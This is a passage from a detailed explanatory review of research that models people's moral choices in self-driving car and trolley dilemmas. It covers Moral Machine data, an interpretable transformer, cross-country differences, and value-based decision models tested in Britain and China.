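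**Children who cross illegally.** Suppose one dilemma sets a girl against an old woman, and another adds a woman to each side. The two added women cancel out in the simple model, so it predicts that the same share of respondents will save the girl's side in both dilemmas. In the Moral Machine, the shares were similar when the girl was crossing legally or there was no signal. When she was crossing illegally in front of the car, 66% saved her if she was alone and 53% saved her side if a woman was with her. The researchers suggest that respondents blame children less than adults for crossing illegally.

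The table gives the drop in support for the younger side, in percentage points, when an adult joins each side. The first figure is for male characters and the second for female ones.

| Car heading for | Younger side's signal | Drop in the Moral Machine | Drop in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger side | Legal | 0, 2 | 6, 4 |
| Younger side | None | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Younger side | Illegal | 12, 13 | 7, 5 |
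| Older side | Legal | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Older side | None | 1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Older side | Illegal | 12, 11 | 6, 8 |

(The column labels in the published results of the experiment would reverse these drops. They contradict the researchers' description, so the labels are probably the wrong way round.)

The researchers predicted a significant drop in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and none in the other eight. Three of the four drops were significant. The exception was for female characters with the car heading for the younger side, where the drop was from 70% to 65% (p = 0.152). One of the other eight comparisons was also significant (p = 0.013).

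The missed prediction is weak evidence against the effect. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect drops as big as those in the Moral Machine, but the drops in the experiment were about half that size. With 489 answers per dilemma, the chance of detecting any one of them was roughly two in three. A bigger problem is that when the car was heading for the younger side, the drops were almost as large for legal crossing as for illegal crossing. The experiment therefore links the effect to illegal crossing only when the car was heading for the older side.

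Another possible explanation is that people penalise each person who crosses illegally, so adding an adult doubles the penalty. If so, adding an adult to both sides when the *older* side is crossing illegally should increase support for the young. In the Moral Machine, that support stayed the same or fell slightly, which fits the researchers' explanation better.

**The benefit of the doubt.** The third pattern appears in dilemmas between a man and a woman or between a large person and an athlete. Respondents tend to favour the woman or the athlete. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for the favoured person, the share of respondents who saved that person was about halfway between the shares who did so when the person was crossing legally and illegally. When the car was heading for the less favoured person, the share who saved them was well below halfway, so respondents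 seemed to treat that person almost as if they were crossing illegally. The researchers suggest that people assume whoever is in the car's path is at fault, unless they already want to save that person.

All eight predictions held in the experiment. With no signal, between 14% and 19% of participants saved the less favoured person, compared with halfway values of 25% to 27%. None of the four differences was significant for the favoured person.

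But the simple model predicts part of this gap too, because the logistic curve bends at low probabilities. Suppose that 14% save a man when there is no signal, and that crossing legally raises his utility by 1.115, the final model's general weight on the signal, while crossing illegally lowers it by the same amount. The shares would then be 33% for legal crossing and 5% for illegal crossing, which average 19% rather than 14%. The halfway value in the experiment was 25%, so the curve could account for nearly half of the gap. It explains only about a quarter of the larger gap in the Moral Machine data, where 19% saved the man and the halfway value was 39%.

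### A transformer small enough to take apart

Besides adding features to a simple model, researchers can find out what a network has learned by examining its internal workings. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, built a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters for this purpose. A transformer is the type of network used in modern language models, and it processes each item of the input using information from the others.

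The input has 23 items for each outcome, covering the characters and circumstances such as the crossing signal and whether the car intervenes. Each item combines its type, its count and the outcome it belongs to. A further item collects information from all the others, and the network turns it into a probability. Swapping the two outcomes should reverse the prediction, but in the trained network it did not always do so, so Goel and colleagues average the predictions for both orders.

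The transformer study used 5.4 million answers from people who had filled in the Moral Machine website's survey, and kept 1.7 million unique dilemmas for testing. The transformer was 77.1% accurate on these, while a smaller version reached 76.5% and a larger one 77.5%. The test set was probably not typical of the Moral Machine. In a dataset of this size, each age dilemma would appear about 100 times on average, so most of the unique dilemmas must have been about numbers of characters or entirely random. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier network's 76.8%.

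Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 dilemmas and estimated how much each character's presence changed the probability that the network would prefer an outcome, adjusting for the number of individuals on each side. A pregnant woman raised this probability by 0.12, a baby in a stroller by 0.11, a girl by 0.09 and a boy by 0.08. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06, a cat by 0.05 and a homeless person by 0.04. These averages don't predict a direct choice between two characters. The old woman's effect is slightly more negative than the cat's, yet in the data that Agrawal and colleagues used, 67% of respondents saved an old woman crossing illegally over a cat crossing legally.

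Goel and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that adds up the characters' values. They extracted a value for each character from the network by comparing characters in pairs, then labelled every test dilemma with the side that had the higher total. The network's choice matched this label 92.1% of the time, compared with 77.7% for always choosing the more common answer.

They then isolated 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the second layer and tested the network without them. Agreement fell by 1.2 points, which is 8.3% of the network's margin over the more common answer. Removing random groups of the same size had almost no effect, so these neurons contribute. But most of the behaviour remains unexplained, either because other parts of the network do the same work or because they take over when these neurons are missing. The 92.1% is more informative about simple value models,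 because adding up one value per character reproduces most of the choices of a network that could have learned something more complicated.

### How much of the error is missing structure?

The hybrid model with 22 weights mispredicted 24.4% of choices. The added features reduced this error by 1.2 percentage points, and the final model and the neural network both remain 3.6 points below the empirical upper bound on accuracy. The other 19.6 points come from people who chose against the majority in the same dilemma, which no model can predict from the dilemma alone. Missing structure therefore accounts for between 5% and 20% of the hybrid model's error, and these minority answers account for at least 80%.

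The true figure for missing structure is probably nearer the lower end, because the upper bound is probably too high. The transformer's accuracy also rose by only one point between its smallest and largest versions. But the earlier network's predictions were off by 12 and 8 percentage points in two dilemmas between old and young characters, each with more than 5,600 answers. Sampling error is less than one point, so either the network missed something about these dilemmas or their data were faulty too.

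Overall accuracy also doesn't reflect some of the improvement. The simple model's prediction for the dilemma with the pregnant woman and the cat was 37 points too low, but dilemmas like this are too small a part of the dataset to affect overall accuracy much.

These studies also cannot show how many of the minority answers reflect different values and how many reflect wavering or slips. Wiedeman and colleagues tested a network on simulated respondents. When the weights in the population had a skewed distribution, the network predicted choices better than a hierarchical model, even though the researchers had given the hierarchical model the population's true averages and covariances. The network had no information about individuals, and further training on eight answers from each person did not significantly improve its predictions. A good score for a network trained on pooled answers is therefore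 not evidence that individual differences are small.

Differences between people can also look like missing structure. In the divided population described earlier, half give youth a weight of 2, half give it −2, and everyone gives legal crossing a weight of 1. With no signal, half would save the younger pedestrian. When the young pedestrian is crossing legally and the old one illegally, 61% save the young one, which corresponds to a utility difference of 0.45. When the two are the same age, 73% save the one crossing legally, a difference of 1. Legality therefore seems to matter less than half as much when the pedestrians differ in age. A network would learn this interaction and a researcher would add a feature for it, although everyone in the population just adds up their values. The experiments on Mechanical Turk compared shares of participants, so they cannot rule out this explanation for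 the three patterns. Testing it would take many more answers from each person.

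## Differences between countries and prediction across them

The neural network trained on 15 million Moral Machine answers had no input for the respondent's country, so it predicts the same split of opinion in Japan as in Mexico. How much this matters depends on how much countries differ, and on whether they disagree about whom to save or only about how strongly they hold the same preference.

### Three clusters of countries

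Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. Samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. For each country they calculated the nine AMCEs, then standardised each attribute to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across countries. They measured the distance between two countries as the straight-line distance between their sets of nine standardised values.

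The clustering method starts with each country in a cluster of its own. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the variation within clusters (Ward's method), until only one cluster remains. The merges form a tree with three large branches at the top:

| Cluster | Examples | Differences from the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
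| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preferences for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France, some territories with French ties | Stronger preferences for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three.

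As a check, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by culture. When each cluster is named after its most common cultural group, the name is correct for 59% of countries, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. But the three labels suggest neater boundaries than the data have. In the nine-cluster version, Vietnam is in the same cluster as Britain and the United States, and Brazil is with Poland and Russia. The researchers also used two indices to score four clustering methods on how compact and well separated their clusters were. Ward's method did not rank first on either index when there were as few as three clusters.

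Standardising the attributes also makes distance a poor guide to prediction error. Across countries, the AMCE ranges from roughly 0 to 0.09 for staying on course and from roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for humans over pets. After standardisation, a typical difference between countries counts equally on either attribute, so two countries can be far apart in the tree because of an attribute that hardly affects choices.

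### Weaker preferences and reversed ones

The Moral Machine website publishes a score for each country on each attribute, rescaled so that the lowest of 117 ranked countries gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{AMCE}_{\text{country}}-\text{AMCE}_{\min}}{\text{AMCE}_{\max}-\text{AMCE}_{\min}}$$

Japan's score of 0.00 for sparing more people is the lowest of all 130 countries, but Japanese respondents still saved the larger group about 69% of the time. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, traced the score back to an AMCE of 0.374 in the original data. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean indifference to the number of deaths, and neither does 0.5, which is the midpoint between the lowest and highest countries.

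The scores for sparing the young show how much the rescaling magnifies differences:

| Country | Public score | Approximate AMCE | Approximate share saving the younger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |

The AMCEs in the table follow from two results that Ng and Kasneci report. The highest AMCE among the ranked countries is 0.585, and the lowest is about 0.32, inferred from how much the scores change when two more territories are added to the ranking. Mexico and China are more than half the scale apart, but the shares of their respondents who save the younger side differ by only about eight percentage points.

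The two territories are Guernsey and Réunion, which have the strongest preferences for the young in the full dataset. Including them would lower Mexico's score from 0.68 to about 0.56, even if every Mexican respondent's answers stayed the same. A rescaled score therefore depends on which countries are at the extremes, so a modeller who wants to predict choices should use the AMCEs.

Ng and Kasneci also found that all 130 countries had positive AMCEs for sparing more people, the young and those of higher status, so countries differed only in how strong these preferences were. Awad and colleagues report that nearly all countries also favoured women.

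A difference in strength can still reverse the majority's choice when attributes conflict. The shares in the table correspond to a utility advantage for the young of about 1.10 in Mexico and 0.72 in China. Suppose the older party has other advantages, such as crossing legally, worth 0.9 in both countries. The model then predicts that 55% of Mexican respondents but only 46% of Chinese respondents will save the young party. A worldwide model is most likely to mispredict the majority's choice in close dilemmas like this one.

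Japan and China also have lower scores than Mexico and the United States on all three attributes that Ng and Kasneci used. Less consistent answers in Japan and China would produce this pattern too, because noise shrinks every effect. Experiments in Britain and China are relevant to this possibility.

### Predicting a country's profile from other facts about it

If national characteristics predicted moral preferences well, a modeller could estimate the profile of a country with no data. Awad and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the countries:

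| National measure | Moral Machine measure | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from the US profile | 0.49 | 72 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| GDP per person | Sparing those crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Sparing those crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
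| Women's health and survival | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |

Individualism here means a culture's emphasis on each person's distinct value rather than on group membership. Awad and colleagues connect the weaker preference for sparing the young in collectivist cultures with the respect those cultures expect people to show their elders. They suggest that people in countries with weak institutions are more tolerant of illegal crossing because they see rules broken more often and violations punished less.

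These correlations are too weak for precise forecasts. A correlation of 0.50 accounts for a quarter of the variation in the rankings, and one of 0.30 accounts for 9%. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law is associated with an increase of 0.034 in the AMCE for legal crossing, which changes the share of respondents who save the legal party by less than two percentage points. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so the 87 countries amount to fewer than 87 independent observations. The main associations remained, however, when the researchers controlled for several other national measures.

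Awad and colleagues see the correlations as a sign that the data are reliable even though the respondents were self-selected. However, in their supplement they offer an explanation of the inequality result that depends on self-selection. People of higher status may be overrepresented among the website's visitors, especially in unequal countries, and may favour characters like themselves. If so, the correlation with inequality partly reflects who visited the website.

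### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The classic trolley problem makes countries easier to compare because everyone can answer the same few questions. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) reported how 70,000 people answered three versions of it on a separate part of the Moral Machine website. The study covered countries where at least 200 people had answered all three. In Switch, people decide whether to divert a runaway vehicle from five people to one. In Footbridge, they decide whether to push a large person into its path. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the vehicle saves them only because the one person's body stops it.

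In every country, respondents were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81%, 72% and 51%.

Earlier studies had been too small to establish this order. Many Labs 2 covered 19 countries, and in two of them respondents seemed to slightly prefer the sacrifice in Loop to the one in Switch, but those two countries had a median of only 39 people per question. In the 2020 data, the gap between Switch and Loop varied a lot among countries with small samples but converged as the samples grew, which suggests that most of the variation was chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples, so countries probably differ in how they judge Footbridge.

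Approval of the push averaged 51% and varied substantially between countries, so most respondents almost certainly approved of it in some countries and rejected it in others. A model can therefore rank the three cases correctly in every country and still get the majority's answer wrong.

Comparisons between two countries can also mislead. American respondents were much more willing to sacrifice one person than Chinese or Japanese respondents. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones. Awad and colleagues conclude that studies comparing only these countries may have overestimated the difference between East and West. For the same reason, a model fitted to Chinese responses could predict judgments poorly in another Asian country.

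The researchers also looked at relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where this is difficult, a lost friend is harder to replace, so people may avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy. Earlier experiments had found that people trust someone less for endorsing the sacrifice, although these were done in Western societies with high relational mobility. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The associations remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, GDP and religiosity.

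Asian countries account for most of this pattern. The correlations among them alone were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, but the published p-values imply that there were only six of them, so the 95% confidence interval for Loop is wide, from 0.05 to 0.98. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

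### What a test of transfer would involve

A modeller could test whether values learned in Mexico predict choices in China by fitting a model to Mexican answers only and testing it on Chinese answers. Its score is hard to interpret without the scores of two other models on the same test answers. One is fitted to other Chinese answers, to measure how much local data would help. The other is fitted to answers from every country except China, to check whether Mexican data alone predict Chinese choices better than the pooled data do. If the training sets differ in size, a model may score higher just because it had more data.

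The approximate shares for Mexico and China suggest what such a test might find in dilemmas where the two groups differ only in age. The Mexican, worldwide and Chinese models would all predict that the majority saves the young, so all three would be right about 67% of Chinese answers. Their log losses would differ slightly, at 0.646 for the Mexican model, 0.644 for the worldwide model and 0.632 for the Chinese model, compared with 0.693 for giving both answers equal probability. The Mexican model would therefore achieve about three-quarters of the Chinese model's improvement over equal probabilities. It would do worse in dilemmas where several attributes conflict. A good test should therefore score close dilemmas separately and report other measures besides accuracy.

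The modeller must also decide how to weight countries in a worldwide result. The Moral Machine has more respondents from countries such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France than from most others. Weighting every respondent equally favours those countries, weighting every country equally gives Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting by population gives China and India the most influence. Awad and colleagues consider all three choices defensible and open to criticism. For a transfer test, the modeller could report the results under all three.

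Published tests of this kind are hard to find for driving dilemmas. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* fitted a set of weights for each of 137 countries but used them to simulate elections, and Hu and colleagues grouped Moral Machine answers by country only to test language models. The closest design is in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024), which trained models on data from one country and tested them on the other. It also describes three ways to predict well in both countries: separate models, one model trained on the merged data, and one that also takes the country as an input. Researchers could make the same comparisons with the public Moral Machine answers.

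Until they do, the published profiles are a partial substitute. They show which side most people will probably favour when a dilemma differs in one attribute, and roughly how inaccurate a model from another country would be. They are less useful when attributes conflict, because two countries can have the same age effect even if one largely ignores age when the younger pedestrians are crossing illegally and the other does not.

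### Recent national studies

Recent national studies could test the country profiles on new people, but the main examples address different questions. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, a 2026 experiment with 1,032 Korean respondents, examined how a car's crash rule, its safety, and liability for accidents affect people's willingness to adopt it.

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, come closer to the Moral Machine. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden, who made 12,815 choices. Respondents imagined that a rock falls in front of a self-driving car carrying one to five passengers. If the car continues, it hits the rock and the passengers die. If it swerves, it kills one to five pedestrians. When nobody was to blame, 78% of choices sacrificed the passengers. The share fell to 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and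 rose to 89% when they were children.

The average respondent valued an extra passenger about as much as an extra pedestrian. But with one pedestrian in the road, this respondent wanted the car to swerve only if it carried about four or more passengers. In the additive model, this corresponds to a fixed penalty of between two and three lives for swerving into pedestrians.

A model built from the Moral Machine's average effects would probably miss this result. It would predict that most people save three passengers over one pedestrian, because the number of lives has one of the strongest effects in those data, while staying on course and sparing pedestrians have the weakest. In the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, and a representative sample of respondents chose how to program cars. Any of these differences from the Moral Machine could have contributed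 to the mismatch, so it doesn't show that Sweden is unusual.

Countries may also agree more about ordinary driving than about unavoidable crashes. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute risk among road users, and found very similar preferences across the countries. A model of risk preferences might therefore transfer well between countries even if a model of crash dilemmas does not.

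### Why the samples may not be comparable

**Internet users.** In the 129 countries whose samples Awad and colleagues did not re-weight, visitors to the website may differ from the public in different ways in different countries. Where few people are online, for example, visitors may be unusually rich or educated for their country. The samples could also hide differences between countries, because young, educated men in different countries may resemble each other more than their countries' populations do. Among people who filled in the survey for the 2020 trolley study, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

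The demographic traits measured in the main Moral Machine survey are unlikely to explain the largest differences between countries, because their effects were all below 0.1, whereas the age effects in Mexico and China differ by about 0.15. A moderate difference in the mix of men and women would explain little of that gap. Respondents may also have differed in traits that the survey did not measure, such as interest in technology.

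The website was only in English from June to November 2016, so its first Japanese and Brazilian visitors had to use a foreign language. The researchers added nine languages by March 2017. Two bilingual native speakers translated each version and then translated it back. Indonesian and Turkish speakers never had a version in their own language. When Awad and colleagues analysed only answers from people who had relied on the pictures, they found nearly the same clusters, with most of the changes among countries with French ties. The translated descriptions are therefore unlikely to have created the clusters, though even these visitors had to understand the question.

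All respondents saw the same kind of crossing and the same red and green signals. Crossing on red may look reckless in a country where nearly everyone waits, and normal in one where few people do. Two respondents could give equal weight to obeying the law and still disagree about how serious the violation is. A fitted weight on "crossing on red" combines these two judgments. This doesn't matter for predicting more answers from the same country, but it could if a modeller applies the weight to a country with different habits.

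If a country has 101 respondents who each complete one session, they answer about 200 age dilemmas, and the standard error of the country's age AMCE is about 0.06. A country with a true value of 0.49, the worldwide figure, could easily get an estimate anywhere from 0.37 to 0.61, a range that covers most of the distance between the lowest and highest ranked countries. The standard error for the country with 448,125 respondents would be below 0.001, but the clustering weighted the two countries' profiles equally. Some countries with few respondents may therefore be in the wrong cluster by chance, and the highest and lowest values are especially likely to partly reflect chance.

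Partial pooling, which Kim and colleagues use for the members of a group, would also help with countries by moving estimates from small samples towards the worldwide average.

In dilemmas about age, the share of answers that save the younger side ranges from about 66% in the lowest country to 79% in the highest. Even if half of all answers came from each of these two countries, country would explain only about 2% of the variance in individual answers. The other 98% would come from people in the same country disagreeing with each other or answering inconsistently. Knowing a person's country therefore adds little to a prediction of their choice. It is much more useful for predicting the national share, where using the highest country's figure for the lowest would be an error of 13 percentage points.

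## Shared values or different response biases: tests in Britain and China

Psychological Value Theory holds that people in different cultures value the same things to much the same degree, but differ in how much evidence they need before they act. If Chinese respondents save the young less often than Mexican respondents do, the reason could therefore be a difference in the evidence they need rather than in how much they value youth. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023), in *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, tested the theory by using American ratings to predict the choices of British and Chinese students. Their dilemmas were general life-and-death choices with no cars in them, so the results apply to driving only indirectly.

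The theory is meant to explain findings such as the one in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014) that Chinese participants were less willing than British ones to sacrifice one person to save five. In terms of the additive model, the theory is roughly that all weights are the same across countries except the one on intervening.

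### Values measured in chimpanzees

The additive models estimate values from choices, whereas researchers using Psychological Value Theory measure them separately. They asked American undergraduates to rate things against a chimpanzee, which they set at 1,000 points. Someone who values a nun twice as much as a chimpanzee would answer 2,000.

*Dynamic Modeling of the Human-Autonomy Collaboration in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (Moran, 2024), a master's thesis that applies the theory to driving, lists some of the results. The median rating was 0 for a terrorist, 5,000 for a judge, 10,000 for an orphan and 15,000 for a soldier. Raters disagreed widely. A quarter rated the judge at 1,000 or less, no higher than the chimpanzee, and a quarter rated the soldier at a million or more.

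The theory treats this spread as noise in perception. Cohen, Campbell and Quinlan use the same model to predict charitable donations in *Psychological Value Theory*, where they compare choosing between two values to judging which of two lines is longer. People make more mistakes and take longer when the lines are close in length. Similarly, the theory assumes that each person's perception of a judge's value varies somewhat from moment to moment, and that the ratings from many people show the range of values any one of them might perceive.

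The similarity of two options is the overlap between their distributions of ratings, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The ratings for a terrorist and a soldier overlap very little, since three-quarters of raters gave the terrorist 100 or less and three-quarters gave the soldier 6,000 or more. The ratings for an orphan and a police officer, who both have a median of 10,000, overlap a lot.

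### A random walk to one of two answers

In a typical dilemma, a thief is about to be killed and a nun is safe. The participant can save the thief, but then the nun will die. The model represents the decision as a random walk between two boundaries, "do something" and "do nothing". At each step it draws one value at random from each person's distribution and moves towards the answer that saves the person with the higher draw. The boundary the walk reaches first is the choice, and the number of steps determines the time taken to decide.

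In the simplest version, every step has the same probability $p$ of going towards the answer that saves the higher-valued person. If the walk starts midway between the boundaries, $b$ steps from each, the probability of saving that person is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}, \qquad U = b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the logistic choice rule again, but the utility difference now has two parts. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ depends on how far apart the values are, and $b$ depends on how much evidence the person requires. From choices alone, we can estimate only the product. Response times can help separate the two, because someone who requires more evidence answers more consistently but also more slowly.

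The walk can also start nearer to one boundary. If it starts nearer to "do nothing", the person needs less evidence to do nothing than to act. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as a belief that acting wrongly is worse than wrongly failing to act. An evaluation bias can also produce inaction, by tilting every step slightly towards doing nothing.

The table gives the predictions of the simple version with $b = 10$ and $p = 0.55$. The starting-point bias moves the start six steps towards "do nothing". The evaluation bias is set to produce the same choices, by changing $p$ to 0.593 when the safe person has the higher value and to 0.506 when the person in danger does.

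| Bias | Who has the higher value | Chance of saving that person | Average steps before doing nothing | Average steps before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 88% | 76 | 76 |
| Starting point | Safe person | 98% | 34 | 102 |
| Starting point | Person in danger | 56% | 34 | 102 |
| Evaluation | Safe person | 98% | 51 | 51 |
| Evaluation | Person in danger | 56% | 99 | 99 |

The two biases can't be told apart from choices alone, but they predict different response times. With a starting-point bias, decisions to act take three times as long as decisions to do nothing. With an evaluation bias, response time depends on the dilemma, not the answer. The published model's predictions are less clear-cut because it also adds noise to each step and gives recent evidence more weight.

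Kim and colleagues had already modelled choices and response times together, fitting a drift-diffusion model to 6,500 Moral Machine decisions by 500 people. They estimated the weights from those decisions. Using ratings collected beforehand is a stricter test, because the modeller cannot adjust the values to fit the decisions.

### American ratings, British and Chinese answers

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* reports three experiments. The first used 23 kinds of people, including a rapist, an addict, a homeless adult, an astronaut and a nun. Each British participant judged 120 randomly chosen pairs. The researchers first showed the text with symbols in place of the two people, then revealed who they were, so that response times would not include the time spent reading the text.

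The second experiment added groups, so a participant might have to choose between 3 nuns and 47 soldiers. The third repeated this in Chinese with students from two Beijing universities, but the researchers left out Members of Parliament as politically sensitive. For each experiment, they fitted the model twice, once with the starting point in the middle and once with it shifted.

| Participants | Number analysed | Variance explained without a shift | Variance explained with a shift | Shift towards doing nothing |
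|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, individuals only | 32 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 10% |
| British, with groups | 58 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4% |
| Chinese, with groups | 39 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 57% |

The 4% shift did not improve the second fit enough to justify an extra parameter, so the researchers kept the model without it. The 57% shift puts the starting point more than halfway from the middle to the "do nothing" boundary, so the boundary for acting is about 3.7 times as far away as the one for doing nothing.

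Adding a single number improved the fit from 0.32 to 0.93, which is impressive because that number has to fit both choices and response times, whether the options are similar or very different. The improvement also shows that the Chinese students' choices depended on something related to the American ratings. If their choices had been unrelated to those ratings, the students would have saved the person with the higher American rating only half the time, and no shift could have produced a good fit.

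Cohen and colleagues also argue that value matters more than the number of lives. The difference in group size explained 34% of the variance in averaged choices in Britain and 31% in China, while a model based on the ratings explained 87% in both countries. But the American raters had valued groups as well as individuals, so their ratings already include any importance they gave to numbers. These pairs also differed in who the people were, unlike those in the Moral Machine's number dilemmas.

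### How much did the American data predict?

The values came from the American ratings, but the shift and four other parameters, including the distance between the boundaries, came from the Chinese answers. Someone with only the American data could have predicted that Chinese students would usually save a nun over a terrorist and would take longer to choose between similar options, but not how often they would refuse to act.

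To address the concern about overfitting, Cohen and colleagues cross-validated the model. It explained 0.82, 0.89 and 0.88 of the variance in the three experiments, only slightly less than before. This is good evidence that the 57% shift did not arise by chance from a few answers. But they still estimated the shift from Chinese data, so the test does not show that the model could predict choices in a country where nobody had measured the bias.

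The other fitted parameters make it harder to attribute the difference to culture. The distance from the middle to each boundary was 145 in the first British experiment, 69 in the second and 158 in China. Since this distance roughly halved between two samples from the same British university, one Chinese sample is not enough to establish a national characteristic. The Chinese students also took part on their own computers, without the practice trials that the British students had in the laboratory.

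The fits are to averages, which is a more serious limitation for predicting judgments in crash dilemmas. The researchers rounded each overlap to the nearest tenth and averaged the answers at each level. The Chinese experiment had 2,145 possible pairs, or nearly 200 per level. Only nine of the pairs set elderly people against orphans. If Chinese and American students disagreed about that choice, the fit would hardly change.

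The pairs also included many easy choices. Seven of the original 23 kinds of people were criminals, so 44% of the pairs in the first experiment set a criminal against a non-criminal. Agreement on these pairs is weak evidence of whether two countries agree on age or social status.

Cohen and colleagues expect small shifts in valuation between cultures, such as a preference for an elderly man over a female child. They say that refuting their evolutionary account would require a much larger difference, such as a culture that values rapists over police officers. That standard may suit an evolutionary theory, but a model of the Moral Machine that wrongly predicted a preference for the elderly man over the girl would miss one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

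The averages also cannot show whether individuals share the same values. According to the theory, one person may save a judge today and a celebrity tomorrow because the perceived values fluctuate, but lasting differences between people could produce the same averages. All three samples were mostly or entirely students, which may hide differences between their countries.

The researchers excluded participants who saved the higher-valued person no more often than chance, assuming they were not paying attention. Because "higher-valued" meant higher in the American ratings, this rule could also remove people with different values, or people who always refused to act and therefore saved the higher-valued person about half the time. It removed six British participants and no Chinese ones, so it did not make the Chinese students look more American, but it may have made the British bias look smaller.

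### Can this explain the Moral Machine?

Cohen and colleagues suspect that decision biases also explain the cultural differences other researchers have found. A strong bias can make people seem to care less about who dies. In the simple random walk, the starting-point bias lowers the average chance of saving the higher-valued person from 88% to 77%, although the values stay the same.

But the bias toward staying on course in the Moral Machine is too small to explain the age gap between countries. Its average effect was at most about 0.09 in any country. In an additive model, a bias of that size would lower a 75% share saving the young by less than half a percentage point, while Mexico and China differ by about eight points. The direction of the bias also fits this explanation poorly, because Western countries had the stronger preference for staying on course. The age gap is therefore more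 likely to come from different values, less consistent answers or different samples of visitors.

### A different bias in variations of the trolley problem

The 2023 study compared a model with a starting-point bias to one with no bias, but did not test an evaluation bias. Cohen and Quinlan (2025), in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, tested both biases with American students to explain why people who would divert a trolley refuse to push someone off a footbridge. The usual explanation, dual-process theory, is that the thought of using personal force triggers an emotional reaction that competes with a calculation of the consequences. Cohen and Quinlan propose that people always weigh consequences, but become more reluctant to act when a wrong action would have worse consequences.

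In the first experiment, either the participant or an unnamed person had to kill the safe person, by strangling or by an unspecified method. The 74 participants analysed chose to act 38% of the time. An evaluation bias fitted the data much better than a starting-point bias (BIC 160 versus 292). The evaluation bias shifted each comparison towards doing nothing by 0.46 standard deviations, and by another 0.14 when participants had to do the killing themselves.

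The second experiment made inaction worse by stating that the person in danger would be tortured to death over several days. Participants acted 44% of the time, and the general bias fell to 0.16. The third replaced strangling with a humane lethal injection, and participants acted 48% of the time. This change almost eliminated the remaining bias, although giving a lethal injection arguably takes as much personal force as pushing someone off a bridge. The final models explained 83% to 89% of the variance in the three experiments, and 74% to 82% in cross-validation.

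These results count against the idea that personal force always makes people less willing to act. However, strangling made no significant difference compared with an unspecified method in either of the first two experiments. If the victim's suffering makes a wrong action worse, strangling should have increased the bias, unless participants imagined the unspecified method as equally painful. None of the experiments used the footbridge dilemma.

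The 2025 study also weakens the 2023 conclusion about shared values. Cohen and Quinlan acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish an evaluation bias from a change in values, because biasing every comparison towards doing nothing has the same effect as adding a constant to the value of whoever is safe. They prefer the evaluation bias interpretation because response criteria in other tasks shift with the consequences of errors, while perceptions generally do not. If the Chinese students' reluctance to act was also an evaluation bias, the data would equally fit the view that the students placed more value on not sacrificing a bystander. This matters less for predicting choices, since either interpretation adds one number per country.

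### What a driving version would look like

Moran made a first attempt with 36 people in a driving simulator. In each person's 12 trials, a car drove itself along a city street until two pedestrians stepped out 35 metres ahead, with labels such as "judge" or "terrorist" above their heads. Participants could take over the steering, but the researchers had halved the strength of the brake.

The choices broadly followed the American ratings. When the pedestrian on the left had a much higher value, participants hit the one on the right 81% of the time. When the pedestrian on the right had a much higher value, they hit the one on the left 59% of the time. The difference probably reflects a bias towards the right, where there was only a dumpster beyond the road, not a wall. Participants also tended to stay in their lane.

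Reaction times did not depend on the difference in value, contrary to the theory. But Moran measured the time until participants first touched the brake or turned the wheel, and many braked before deciding whom to hit. A better test would remove the brake and record when participants commit to a lane. Moran suggests using videos in which participants can only stay or turn.

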